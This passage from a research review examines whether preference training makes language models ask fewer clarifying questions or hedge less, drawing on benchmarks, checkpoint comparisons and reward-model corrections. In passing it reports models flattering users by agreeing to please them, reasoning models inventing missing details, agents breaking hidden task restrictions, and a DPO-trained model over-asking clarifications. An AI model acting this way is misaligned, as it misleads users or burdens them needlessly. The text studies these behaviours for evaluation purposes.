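| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time on the complete versions. The estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume a reply would supply everything missing and ignore any restriction the agent broke before asking.

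The clearest evidence that agents ask too little comes from runs with a missing goal. In one task, the instructions specified an input file and what the agent mustn't do with it, but not what to produce. An agent should clearly ask in that case, but across all the tasks with missing goals, agents asked less than a third of the time.

The agents asked about missing constraints only 4.9% of the time, but this is harder to fault because they had no way of knowing that a restriction existed. Some instructions even encouraged them to break it. One scheduling task told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", although the hidden rules prohibited opening that material. The low ask rate is worrying for anyone who relies on agents to discover unstated limits, but it doesn't show that the agents misjudged the information they had.

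The harness affected the ask rate more than the model did. On the incomplete tasks, average ask rates ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro across models, and from 8.5% for OpenClaw to 26.6% for NullClaw across harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. NullClaw's higher ask rate only partly reflected good judgement, because its ask rate on the complete tasks was also about 6 percentage points higher than that of the other harnesses.

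Huang and colleagues ran the Codex harness in non-interactive mode. Some developers' rules tell a model not to ask when nobody may be there to reply, and an agent following such a rule would look as though it had failed to notice the missing information. Auditors should therefore run every model in the same harness and say clearly whether a user is available.

### How much unnecessary questions cost

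*AM-BENCH* records whether an agent asked at all. The July 2026 benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* also measures how much a model gains from its questions over a whole conversation. Each test starts with an ambiguous request and a hidden meaning. The model can ask up to five questions, and another language model plays the user. The reward for the conversation is

reward = 1 if the model identifies the right meaning (otherwise 0) − cost of the words it uses − penalties for unhelpful turns

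Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's reward. Normalised regret is regret divided by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means the model matches the planner, and 1 means it does no better than the best immediate answer.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
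| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout and K2-V2 have nearly the same normalised regret for opposite reasons. Llama usually finds the right meaning but asks too many questions, while K2-V2 almost never asks and is usually wrong. A developer couldn't tell from regret alone whether to encourage or discourage questions.

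K2Think V2's extreme score is due more to the length of its responses than to its questions. Its length penalty averaged 4.58 per conversation, compared with 0.22 for Llama, although it asked only about twice as many questions. The benchmark penalizes every token (a word or part of a word) the assistant produces, so a wordy model can have high regret even if it asks at the right moments. A fixed penalty per question, with length reported separately, would be more useful for an audit of clarifying behaviour.

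The comparison also unfairly favours the planner, which is given a list of the possible meanings and the details that distinguish them, while the model must generate the possible meanings from the request alone. Part of the gap between them may reflect missing knowledge instead of poor judgement about when to ask.

The simulated user's behaviour also affects the results. When the user gave vague replies instead of cooperative ones, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.98 questions per conversation, up from 1.07, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43. A change in the simulator could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

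The benchmark's rule for choosing prompts is worth copying. The researchers kept an ambiguous prompt only if a reader could see the ambiguity without looking anything up. They kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several famous scientists had that name, and dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone would mean the footballer. But all its prompts are ambiguous, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a model asks for clarification when the request is clear.

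### Missing details that the model may not need

AskBench, the test that Zhao and colleagues built by removing details from exam questions, also measures whether a model asks for the right information. It has 400 incomplete questions, 100 from each of four sets covering mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. The model has three turns and must answer on the last. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the model obtained every missing detail before answering. Another measure counts the conversations in which it asked a question when there was nothing left to find out.

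Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both released in 2025, had coverage of only 12.4% and 11.8%, and neither asked a redundant question. This looks like a strong reluctance to ask, although Gemini gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, so it was right without having all the details in at least 44% of conversations.

Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple choice. In other cases the missing detail probably didn't matter. When the researchers checked 50 of the incomplete questions, they found some where the removed information wasn't strictly decisive. If a model can reliably answer without a detail, it doesn't need to ask for it, so low coverage overstates how often these models failed to ask a necessary question.

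### Why accuracy needs an ask rate beside it

Half of AskBench's 800 questions lack details, and the other half contain misleading claims. To test models on clear requests too, Zhao and colleagues used IN3, a set of agent instructions that its creators had labelled vague or clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked clarifying questions on 11.8% of the vague tasks, GPT-4.1 on 17.7% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 64.7%. None of the three asked any on the clear tasks.

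The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, which is too small to measure unnecessary questions reliably. A model that asked questions on 30% of clear tasks would still have about a 6% chance of asking none on the eight sampled. The rates also depend heavily on the procedure. In a stricter version with only two turns, Gemini asked questions on 70.6% of the vague tasks.

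*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used IN3 to compare several ways of training Qwen3-4B, with decision accuracy as the measure in its main results. The untrained model scored 65.7%, and standard reinforcement learning on task results raised this only to 66.1%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised it to 77.5%. The CLEAT method, which trains the model alongside a second component that predicts whether a question will help, reached 84.0%.

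Two models with 84% accuracy can behave very differently. The table shows how two models could reach each score on 100 tasks, 68 vague and 32 clear, the same mix as in Zhao's sample.

| Decision accuracy | Asks on vague tasks | Asks on clear tasks | Overall ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 68 of 68 | 16 of 32 | 84% |
| 84% | 52 of 68 | 0 of 32 | 52% |
| 66% | 34 of 68 | 0 of 32 | 34% |
| 66% | 60 of 68 | 26 of 32 | 86% |

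Standard reinforcement learning barely changed Qwen's accuracy, but a model's behaviour could change a lot while its accuracy stayed the same. In the table, a model could go from asking on 34 tasks to asking on 86 and still score 66%. An auditor who measured only accuracy would conclude that training had no effect on how often the model asks, and might mistake the same change for a great improvement if they measured only the ask rate.

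Neither number measures whether the model asked about the right thing. On IN3, the model trained with CLEAT recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, so it often noticed that a task was vague without finding out everything it needed.

CLEAT's training method includes a useful way to measure how much a question helps a particular model. It runs the model repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, sometimes asking about a given detail first and sometimes letting the model continue as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in average results. Unlike regret, this measure doesn't require an ideal planner. It also reflects whether the model uses the reply, so a question has no value if the model ignores the reply, even an informative one.

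### Evidence from real conversations

Benchmark designers decide in advance what the user meant, but real conversations seldom make this clear. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations, including public ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset and Bing Chat sessions. Assistants were a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and a sixteenth as likely to ask a follow-up question. Early failures to establish what the user meant also predicted trouble later in the conversation.

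The logs make it harder to dismiss the benchmark results as a product of artificial prompts. The comparison with people is weaker, because the human conversations came from MultiWOZ, in which one person helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel or a train. Someone booking a hotel room for another person has to ask about dates and the number of guests, whereas someone asked for a poem can often write one straight away, so part of the gap may come from the difference in tasks. The logs also can't be used to identify cases where a question would have helped but the user accepted a wrong answer without noticing.

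### What finished models can't show

None of these results shows that preference training made models ask less. Another training stage could have caused a low ask rate, or the rate might have been low from the start.

Comparing related models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. In the regret benchmark, K2-V2 asked 0.002 questions per conversation and K2Think V2 asked 4.08, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one stage of training. Settings can matter even when the weights stay the same. Turning off the reasoning mode lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's average from 1.07 questions to 0.96 and raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 1.06 to 1.16. To attribute a change to preference training, researchers need checkpoints from immediately before and after it, tested with the same prompts, settings and classifier.

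## Comparing models before and after preference training

A checkpoint test runs the same prompts on saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training. The usual copies are the base model (before any training on instructions), the model after supervised fine-tuning, and several copies from preference training. If the ask rate differs between two copies tested under the same conditions, the cause is either the training between them or chance.

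The sampling settings must also stay the same, and they should allow some randomness because an ask rate is a probability. Suppose the chance of asking about the football request falls from 20% to 5%. If the auditor always takes the model's most probable response, neither copy may ever ask, and the auditor will miss the fall. Sampling several responses per prompt would reveal it.

Developers have published suitable checkpoints for many open models. *Coopshift* (2026) lists a base, a fine-tuned and a further-trained checkpoint for each of seven model families, including Olmo 3, Tulu 3 and Zephyr, and *Represented but misread* (2026) adds Olmo 2 and Apertus 1.5. These lists give one checkpoint per stage, so testing several points within preference training may require rerunning that stage.

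A checkpoint's name doesn't always show which training stages came before it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for the Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had learned to write out its reasoning. Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned Instruct model therefore measures the effect of two rounds of fine-tuning. In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning comes before DPO, so the effect of DPO should be measured against the checkpoint from the reinforcement-learning stage.

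Each stage also inherits the effects of earlier ones. If DPO removes clarifying questions and the ask rate stays low during later reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning might still have removed them had DPO not come first. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models in five ways: fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning then DPO, fine-tuning then reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning then both in either order.

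### Prompting a base model

A base model treats an instruction as text to continue, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. Given only "Who is the highest paid football player?", it might produce five more trivia questions. A poorly designed classifier could count those as clarifying questions, making the ask rate seem to drop sharply during fine-tuning.

The auditor can avoid this by putting the request in a transcript between a user and an assistant that ends where the assistant's reply should begin. The auditor then has to cut off the output where the model starts writing the user's next message. Example exchanges help the base model follow the format, but they also influence how often it asks clarifying questions, so every checkpoint should get the same examples.

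Fine-tuned models usually take input in a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. *AbstentionBench* used templates only for its instruction-tuned models. This is reasonable, but it means that both the weights and the format change between the base model and the first fine-tuned copy. Running the fine-tuned model in both formats separates the two effects. If it produces clarifying questions on 10% of prompts in the plain transcript and 4% in its template, the format accounts for 6 points of any apparent fall.

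*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used a similar control on Olmo 3. The researchers ran the Think models with their written reasoning suppressed, to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the learned weights.

Even in a suitable format, a base model's ask rate partly reflects the text it is continuing. In Shaikh's emotional-support conversations, the base version of Llama 7B asked a clarifying question in 3.01% of its turns, close to the human rate of 3.05%. The model may have been imitating the human supporter's earlier turns. Comparing the fine-tuned copy with the preference-trained ones better isolates the effect of preference training, because they can all use the same template and have all learned to act as assistants.

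### Why commercial models are a poor substitute

As with the K2 models, a difference between two commercial models can't be traced to preference training. Clarification rates can differ greatly even within one model family. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to work out which object a description referred to. Qwen-72B asked for clarification on 24% of items, Qwen-7B on fewer than 0.1%, and GPT-5-mini on 13%.

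A consistent trend across many releases is more persuasive, but it still doesn't identify a cause. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on questions such as "Luna is the better choice, right?", asked about naming a cat. In most model families, newer releases were less likely than older ones to agree when the user added "right?". Parikh notes that newer models are also generally more capable and deliberate more, and doesn't claim to know what caused the change.

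Parikh then ran the questions on checkpoints from four open training pipelines. None resisted "right?" at any stage the way the newer commercial models did. The open recipes may lack whatever produced this resistance, and they may also lack whatever affects how commercial models treat clarifying questions. A test on open checkpoints can therefore show what a published recipe does, but not how training changed GPT or Claude.

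### Agreement with people fell during DPO

Shaikh and colleagues ran the early checkpoint test that researchers most often need to address when they attribute models' lack of questions to preference training. They followed the training recipe for Zephyr, an open chat model, starting from the base model Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it for three epochs (passes through the data) on a filtered version of UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints.

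They then chose the fine-tuned checkpoint that agreed best with people and trained it with DPO for three more epochs on UltraFeedback, in which questions are less common among preferred responses. They again saved ten checkpoints. Each of the 20 checkpoints wrote its own version of the supporter's turns in 100 emotional-support conversations, and the researchers calculated kappa, which measures agreement with the human supporter beyond chance.

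Kappa showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell during DPO for all three behaviours the researchers measured. The correlation between DPO training steps and kappa was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements such as "I see".

A penalty on questions would produce this pattern, but the correlation of −0.78 is uncertain because it comes from only ten checkpoints. If they were independent measurements, the 95% interval would run from about −0.95 to −0.29. The real uncertainty is larger because the checkpoints come from one training run, and each inherits most of its weights from the one before.

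DPO started from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest of ten noisy scores. That score is probably high partly by luck, so a lower score at the next checkpoint would be unsurprising even if DPO had no effect. Luck explains an initial drop better than a decline that continues through DPO.

The correlation of −0.78 also measures only how steadily kappa fell, so a drop from 0.12 to 0.10 could give the same value as a drop from 0.12 to 0. The trend doesn't establish that the model asked fewer questions either, because kappa falls both when a model stops asking where a person would have asked and when it starts asking where a person wouldn't.

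### Fewer questions or worse timing?

Shaikh's team also published ask rates for a fine-tuned Mistral model, a DPO-trained Mistral model, and the Archangel models. The Archangel models are versions of Llama 7B that other researchers trained in several ways on a mixture of human feedback, including HH-RLHF. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the rates and kappas.

| Model | Ask rate | Kappa | Questions (approx.) | Asked where the person asked (approx.) |
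|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.47% | 0.124 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 0.93% | 0.098 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 7B, base | 3.01% | 0.145 | 26 | 4 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 2.24% | 0.144 | 19 | 4 |
| Llama 7B, then DPO | 2.11% | 0.052 | 18 | 2 |
| Llama 7B, then PPO | 2.58% | 0.065 | 22 | 2 |

The counts are based on an assumed total of about 860 supporter turns per model. This total fits the published rates better than 1,100, the approximate number of supporter turns that 100 conversations of 22 messages could contain. For example, the lowest nonzero rate for any model was 0.12%, which is one turn in 860 but not a whole number of turns in 1,100. Assuming the same number of turns, the human supporters asked about 26 clarifying questions.

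The ask rates don't show that preference training removes clarifying questions. The Mistral rate doubled after DPO. In the Archangel models, DPO lowered the rate by 0.13 percentage points, or about one question, and PPO raised it by 0.34 points. The largest fall, from 3.01% to 2.24%, came during fine-tuning.

Kappa fell in all three comparisons, so the results are more consistent evidence of worse timing than of fewer questions. The fine-tuned Llama model asked 19 questions, about four of them at points where the human supporter also asked one. After PPO, it asked 22, but only about two were at such points. Measuring the ask rate alone would have shown a slight improvement.

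This is still weak evidence, because the entire drop in the Archangel kappas amounts to about two matches. In the Mistral comparison, one fewer match would have cut the fine-tuned model's kappa from 0.12 to about 0.06. The published 95% intervals run from about −0.04 to 0.28 for the fine-tuned model and from about −0.03 to 0.22 for the DPO model. Both include zero, and they overlap almost completely.

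The doubling of the Mistral ask rate is no better supported. If both models were equally likely to ask, 12 questions would split eight to four or more unevenly about 39% of the time. When a behaviour is rare, a few responses can double or halve its rate, and kappa is even less stable because it depends on two rare events coinciding. The three comparisons also use the same human conversations, so they aren't independent confirmations.

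Follow-up questions were common enough to give a clearer result, with their rate falling by 3 to 4 percentage points in each comparison (from 20.0% to 16.0% in Mistral, for instance). Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO lowered the Archangel models' use of the three behaviours by 7.0% on average. Follow-up questions fell by 20% and acknowledgements by 16%, but clarifying questions rose by 15%. Citing this experiment as proof that preference training reduces clarifying questions therefore relies mostly on changes in the other two behaviours.

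### Certainty and uncertainty wording

To study hedging, Zhou and colleagues counted uncertain and certain wording in each model's answers to exam questions. They compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned on instructions) and text-davinci-003 (also trained on human feedback). They also compared base versions of Llama 2 with the chat versions.

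The base and instruction-tuned models used more uncertain than certain wording, while the models trained on human feedback used more certain than uncertain wording. In the GPT-3 family, this change appeared between the second and third models. Zhou's team concludes that training on human feedback introduced the preference for certainty, which is consistent with the penalty they found in an open reward model.

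The Llama 2 comparison can't support this on its own, because the chat models had been through both fine-tuning and training on human feedback. The GPT-3 comparison separates the two stages, but its three models are commercial releases that may differ in more than the named training stage.

The result is also about how models express confidence when asked to. Of the 49 prompt wordings in the main experiment, 40 explicitly asked for an expression of certainty or uncertainty. With the standard exam prompt, models hardly ever volunteered one. A model might therefore switch from "I think" to "I'm certain" in this test without changing how often it hedges in ordinary use.

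Improved accuracy could also explain some of the switch, since a later model that gets more answers right should sound more certain. A stronger test would compare the checkpoints' wording separately on right and wrong answers, because more confident wording on wrong answers would be hard to defend.

The main experiment produced nearly 14,000 responses per model, and more than half contained some expression of confidence, so sample size is much less of a problem here than in Shaikh's study. The evidence that preference training changes how models express uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces clarifying questions, despite weaker control over how the models were trained.

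### Later tests on open checkpoints

Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 replication that counts clarifying questions separately at each training stage. The closest comparison is in *AbstentionBench*, which tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 across the Tulu 3 stages. The table gives average recall, the share of prompts calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
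|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.51 | 0.66 |

At both sizes, recall rose by 10 percentage points during DPO, whereas a general penalty on doubt would be expected to lower it. But the benchmark counts clarifying questions, hedges, "I don't know" and answers covering several readings alike, so a model could gain 10 points by hedging more while asking less. Tulu 3 had also trained on examples from CocoNot, whose test prompts are part of the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with similar prompts.

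Prompts with missing context, such as a maths problem without the necessary figures, were the exception to the improvement. Recall on these prompts dropped sharply during fine-tuning and ended below the base model's level. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few of them, but the change of prompt format between the two copies may also have contributed. If the result holds, an auditor who started with the fine-tuned model would miss the stage that did the most damage.

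The small drop in the last stage may be noise, but a separate comparison gives more reason to suspect training on checkable answers. Two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and often invented the missing details.

Checkpoint tests have given a clearer result for flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of agreeing with users to please them more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model on separate parts of the preference data. Training on pairs judged by GPT led to less of this agreement than training on pairs that simply matched a large model's response with a small model's. The same procedure could identify which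 part of a dataset changes how often a model asks clarifying questions.

In Parikh's test, the base models agreed about equally often whether the user sounded unsure ("maybe?") or confident ("right?"). By the final stage, the models from all four pipelines agreed 10 to 28 percentage points more often when the user sounded unsure, so the gap most likely comes from post-training.

Results from one recipe may not transfer to another. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten responses to each question. All ten were essentially alike on 4.0% of questions for Zephyr, whose recipe Shaikh's team had copied, but on only 0.5% for the finished Tulu 3 model. If DPO affects variety so differently in the two recipes, its effect on clarifying questions could easily differ too.

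DPO can make a model ask too many clarifying questions. In *It Depends* (2025), researchers trained a model on about 1,370 responses, including 30 basic cases in which the user's question was clearly ambiguous. On a separate test set in five languages, the model's responses shifted significantly towards clarification and hedging. The researchers considered this a drawback for users and recommended adding examples that encourage direct answers.

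### How many responses the test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall in the ask rate from 3% to 2%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of responses needed from each checkpoint is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 responses per checkpoint. With 860 turns, as in Shaikh's comparisons, the chance of detecting the same fall is about 26%. A non-significant result from a test that small is almost no evidence that the ask rate stayed the same.

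The design of the test changes the requirement considerably:

| Design | Responses per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each checkpoint, 3% to 2% | 3,800 |
| Same prompts for both, 3% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Different prompts, 3% to 2%, imperfect classifier | 8,900 |
| Different prompts, all ambiguous, 30% to 20% | 290 |

The second row assumes that both checkpoints ask on the same 1% of prompts. Those prompts cancel out, so only prompts where just one checkpoint asks add noise. The third row uses the classifier from the earlier example, which finds 85% of clarifying questions and wrongly flags 2% of other responses. After the fall in clarifying questions, more than half of its flags would be false alarms, so the comparison needs over twice as many responses.

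Choosing better prompts helps most. The fall from 30% to 20% is the same in relative terms, but detecting it takes less than a tenth as many responses. It is also more informative, because these are prompts where the user needed a question. The auditor still needs a separate set of clear prompts.

Writing more prompts and sampling each one once or twice is usually a better use of the budget than sampling the same prompts repeatedly. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, taking ten per prompt raises the required sample size in the first row from 3,800 to about 14,000.

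Measuring when models ask clarifying questions takes more data than measuring how often they ask, if the auditor samples conversations at random. The fine-tuned Archangel model asked at about 15% of the points where a person had asked, and the DPO version at about 8%. Detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 320 such points for each model. People asked in only 3% of turns, so the auditor would have to go through more than 10,000 turns to find 320. It is far more efficient to select turns where people asked, add a similar number where they didn't, and compare the models' ask rates on each group.

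Extra prompts can't make up for having only one training run, because another run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, might end with a different ask rate. If the ask rate varies by a percentage point between runs, a one-point fall in a single run could easily be due to chance. Shaikh's training took one day on a single GPU, so repeating it several times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint would be feasible.

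## Testing whether the penalty caused the change and whether the ability remains

Even if an audit finds that labellers mark down clarifying questions, and a checkpoint test finds that the model asks fewer of them after training on those labellers' choices, the penalty may not have caused the drop. Preference training changes many things at once, and any of them could affect how often a model asks questions or admits doubt.

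In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama chat model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalised hedges heavily in Fein and colleagues' tests. The chat model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level. The researchers then subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, although the new penalty was only on length, while accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

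Training on a reward model that penalises doubt didn't make this chat model more confident, and a penalty on something else did. Stated confidence is only a rough proxy for hedging, but the experiment warns that a penalty may not change the behaviour it targets, and that a change in behaviour may come from a different penalty. A length penalty might even make a model ask more clarifying questions, because a question is usually shorter than an answer.

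### Changing the labels and training again

To find out whether the penalty caused the fall, an auditor can change the labels that carry it and repeat the training. Every run starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and uses the same prompts, responses and settings. Only the labels differ:

- the original labels
- new labels on some of the suspect pairs, in which a direct answer beat a clarifying question on an ambiguous prompt
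- new labels on an equal number of random pairs

Wrong labels add noise, which weakens everything a model learns from the data and so keeps its ask rate closer to where it started. Without the random changes in the third version, an auditor could mistake this for the effect of removing the penalty.

Clarifying questions tend to be short, so relabelling the suspect pairs also teaches the model that short responses can win. Completely random pairs don't control for this, so it's better to draw them from pairs in which a similarly short response lost and neither response asked a question. If relabelling each set raises the ask rate equally, the cause was probably length.

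The number of labels to change depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose 1,000 pairs compare a clarifying question with a direct answer on ambiguous prompts, and the question won 400 of them. Relabelling 100 of its losses removes the penalty by giving each side 500 wins. Relabelling all 600 makes the question win every time, which would show that labels can train a model to ask, but not that the original, much milder penalty had trained it to stop.

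These are invented results for a test that removes the penalty:

| Model | Asks on ambiguous prompts | Asks on clear prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20% | 3% |
| Original labels | 8% | 2% |
| Random pairs relabelled | 9% | 2% |
| Suspect pairs relabelled | 16% | 3% |

Preference training on the original labels lowered the ask rate on ambiguous prompts by 12 percentage points. The ask rate was 7 points higher after relabelling the suspect pairs than after relabelling random ones, so the penalty in those pairs accounts for about 7 of the 12 points. Something else in the data or the training method caused the rest. The ask rate on clear prompts hardly changed. This matters because a model that had learned to ask more often on all prompts would also have a higher ask rate on ambiguous ones.

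Each version needs several training runs. If the ask rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, five runs per version give the 7-point difference a margin of error of about 3 points.

If relabelling the suspect pairs made no difference, the auditor could rule out those pairs as the cause, but not the rest of the dataset. Pairs that contain no clarifying question could also create a penalty, for example if their labels generally favour responses that give more information.

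### A precedent with refusals

Movva and colleagues used relabelling to change what a reward model learned about refusals. In LMArena's votes, responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than responses that didn't. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct. Users had asked for something toxic, and voters chose the response that supplied it.

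The team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was 8.9% with the original labels and rose as they swapped more pairs, reaching 46.2% at 1,000. Accuracy on the other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

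In this case, random noise can't easily explain the improvement. Noise would pull a score of 8.9% towards the 25% expected from guessing, but not well past it. The same argument doesn't work for an ask rate, because if preference training lowers the rate from 20% to 8%, noise could raise it most of the way back.

The experiment did not test clarifying questions, or train a chat model on the new rewards to see whether it refused more toxic requests. It also reversed a preference instead of neutralising it. Reversal suits toxic requests, where the original choices were plainly wrong, but it suits clarifying questions less well because a clarifying question can be the worse response.

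Repeating it for questions would require changing fewer labels but choosing them more carefully. In *Helpful and Harmless*, 24% of pairs set direct advice against a clarifying question, and the question won about 46.5% of them. A sample of 10,000 pairs from the dataset would therefore include about 2,400 of this kind, and relabelling about 84 of them would make questions and direct advice win equally often. But the feature that identifies these pairs does not depend on the prompt, so the auditor would first have to pick out the ambiguous requests. Otherwise, many of the changes would reward pointless questions.

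### Removing the hedging direction from a reward model

For hedges, there is a way to remove much of a penalty without changing any labels or retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues do it by editing the reward model's internal activity. Just before producing a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded h for hundreds of answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the hedging direction:

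p = (average h with the hedge − average h without it) / length of that difference

They then removed the part of h that lies along p and let the reward model score what was left:

h(corrected) = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far a response points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. For hedges, the team used α = 1, which removes all of it.

If the last layer of the reward model just multiplies h by a list of weights w and adds the results, the effect on the score is easy to calculate:

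r(corrected) = r − α(p · h)(w · p)

In the earlier example, a plain answer about Ronaldo scored 3.1 and a hedged one scored 1.9. If w · p is −2, and p · h is 0.1 for the plain answer and 0.7 for the hedged one, the correction adds 0.2 to the first score and 1.4 to the second, so both become 3.3.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks before and after the correction. The last two columns compare a plain and a hedged version of the right answer. One covers questions where the reward model had ranked the plain right answer above the plain wrong one, and the other covers the rest.

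| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one | Plain version wins, ranked correctly | Plain version wins, ranked incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
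| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |

Hedging a right answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the correction nearly eliminated this loss. More encouragingly, the remaining preference depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always preferred the plain version. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 39% when it hadn't, a difference the general penalty had mostly hidden.

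There are exceptions. On school maths, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version 61% of the time when it had ranked the answers incorrectly. The OpenAssistant model still did no better than chance at preferring a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one, because it could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction, so it doesn't seem to damage the reward model in general. In 257 benchmark cases where the correction changed which response scored highest, GPT-5.1 rated the expressed uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 for the old ones. The correction therefore has some effect on ordinary responses, but a much weaker one than on answers that all begin with the same phrase.

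### What a corrected reward does to a chat model

Fein's team did not train a chat model on the corrected rewards, so this work doesn't show whether such a model would hedge more, or whether it would hedge only when it should. They came closest when they applied a similar correction for length and had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses. On a measure that adjusts for length, the picks improved for four of the five reward models and got worse for the AllenAI one.

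Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether correcting a reward model will improve the chat model trained with it, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same and changes only the chat model that training starts from. Depending on the starting model, the corrected reward can produce a real improvement, swap one bias for another or make the chat model worse. They recommend using at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery in their outputs. An audit of clarifying behaviour would also measure how often the models ask clarifying questions on ambiguous and clear prompts.

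They also point out that the scale of the rewards could easily mislead an auditor, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the setting that keeps a chat model close to its starting point. Fein's correction shrank the average gap between good and bad responses from 10.7 points to 7.6 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 20.2 to 5.2 for another Skywork model. A chat model trained on the smaller rewards with the same β would learn less of everything, so it might keep more of its original hedges for that reason alone. To avoid this, the auditor should rescale the corrected rewards before training.

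Applying the method to clarifying questions would be harder. Responses that only ask a question also lack an answer, so removing the average difference in direction between them and direct answers could stop the reward from depending on whether a response is informative. It would be better to start with responses that all contain a provisional answer, half followed by a clarifying question and half by a neutral sentence of the same length.

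Even then, removing one direction may not be enough. A good correction would remove the penalty on ambiguous prompts and leave it on clear ones, but the formula applies the same correction to both. Fein's team had this problem with flattery, where agreeing with the user is right or wrong depending on what the user believes. On school maths, removing the direction for agreement made the AllenAI model accept wrong suggestions more often (89% of the time, up from 76%) and accept correct suggestions much less often on questions it had got wrong (28%, down from 96%).

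### Lost ability or suppressed behaviour

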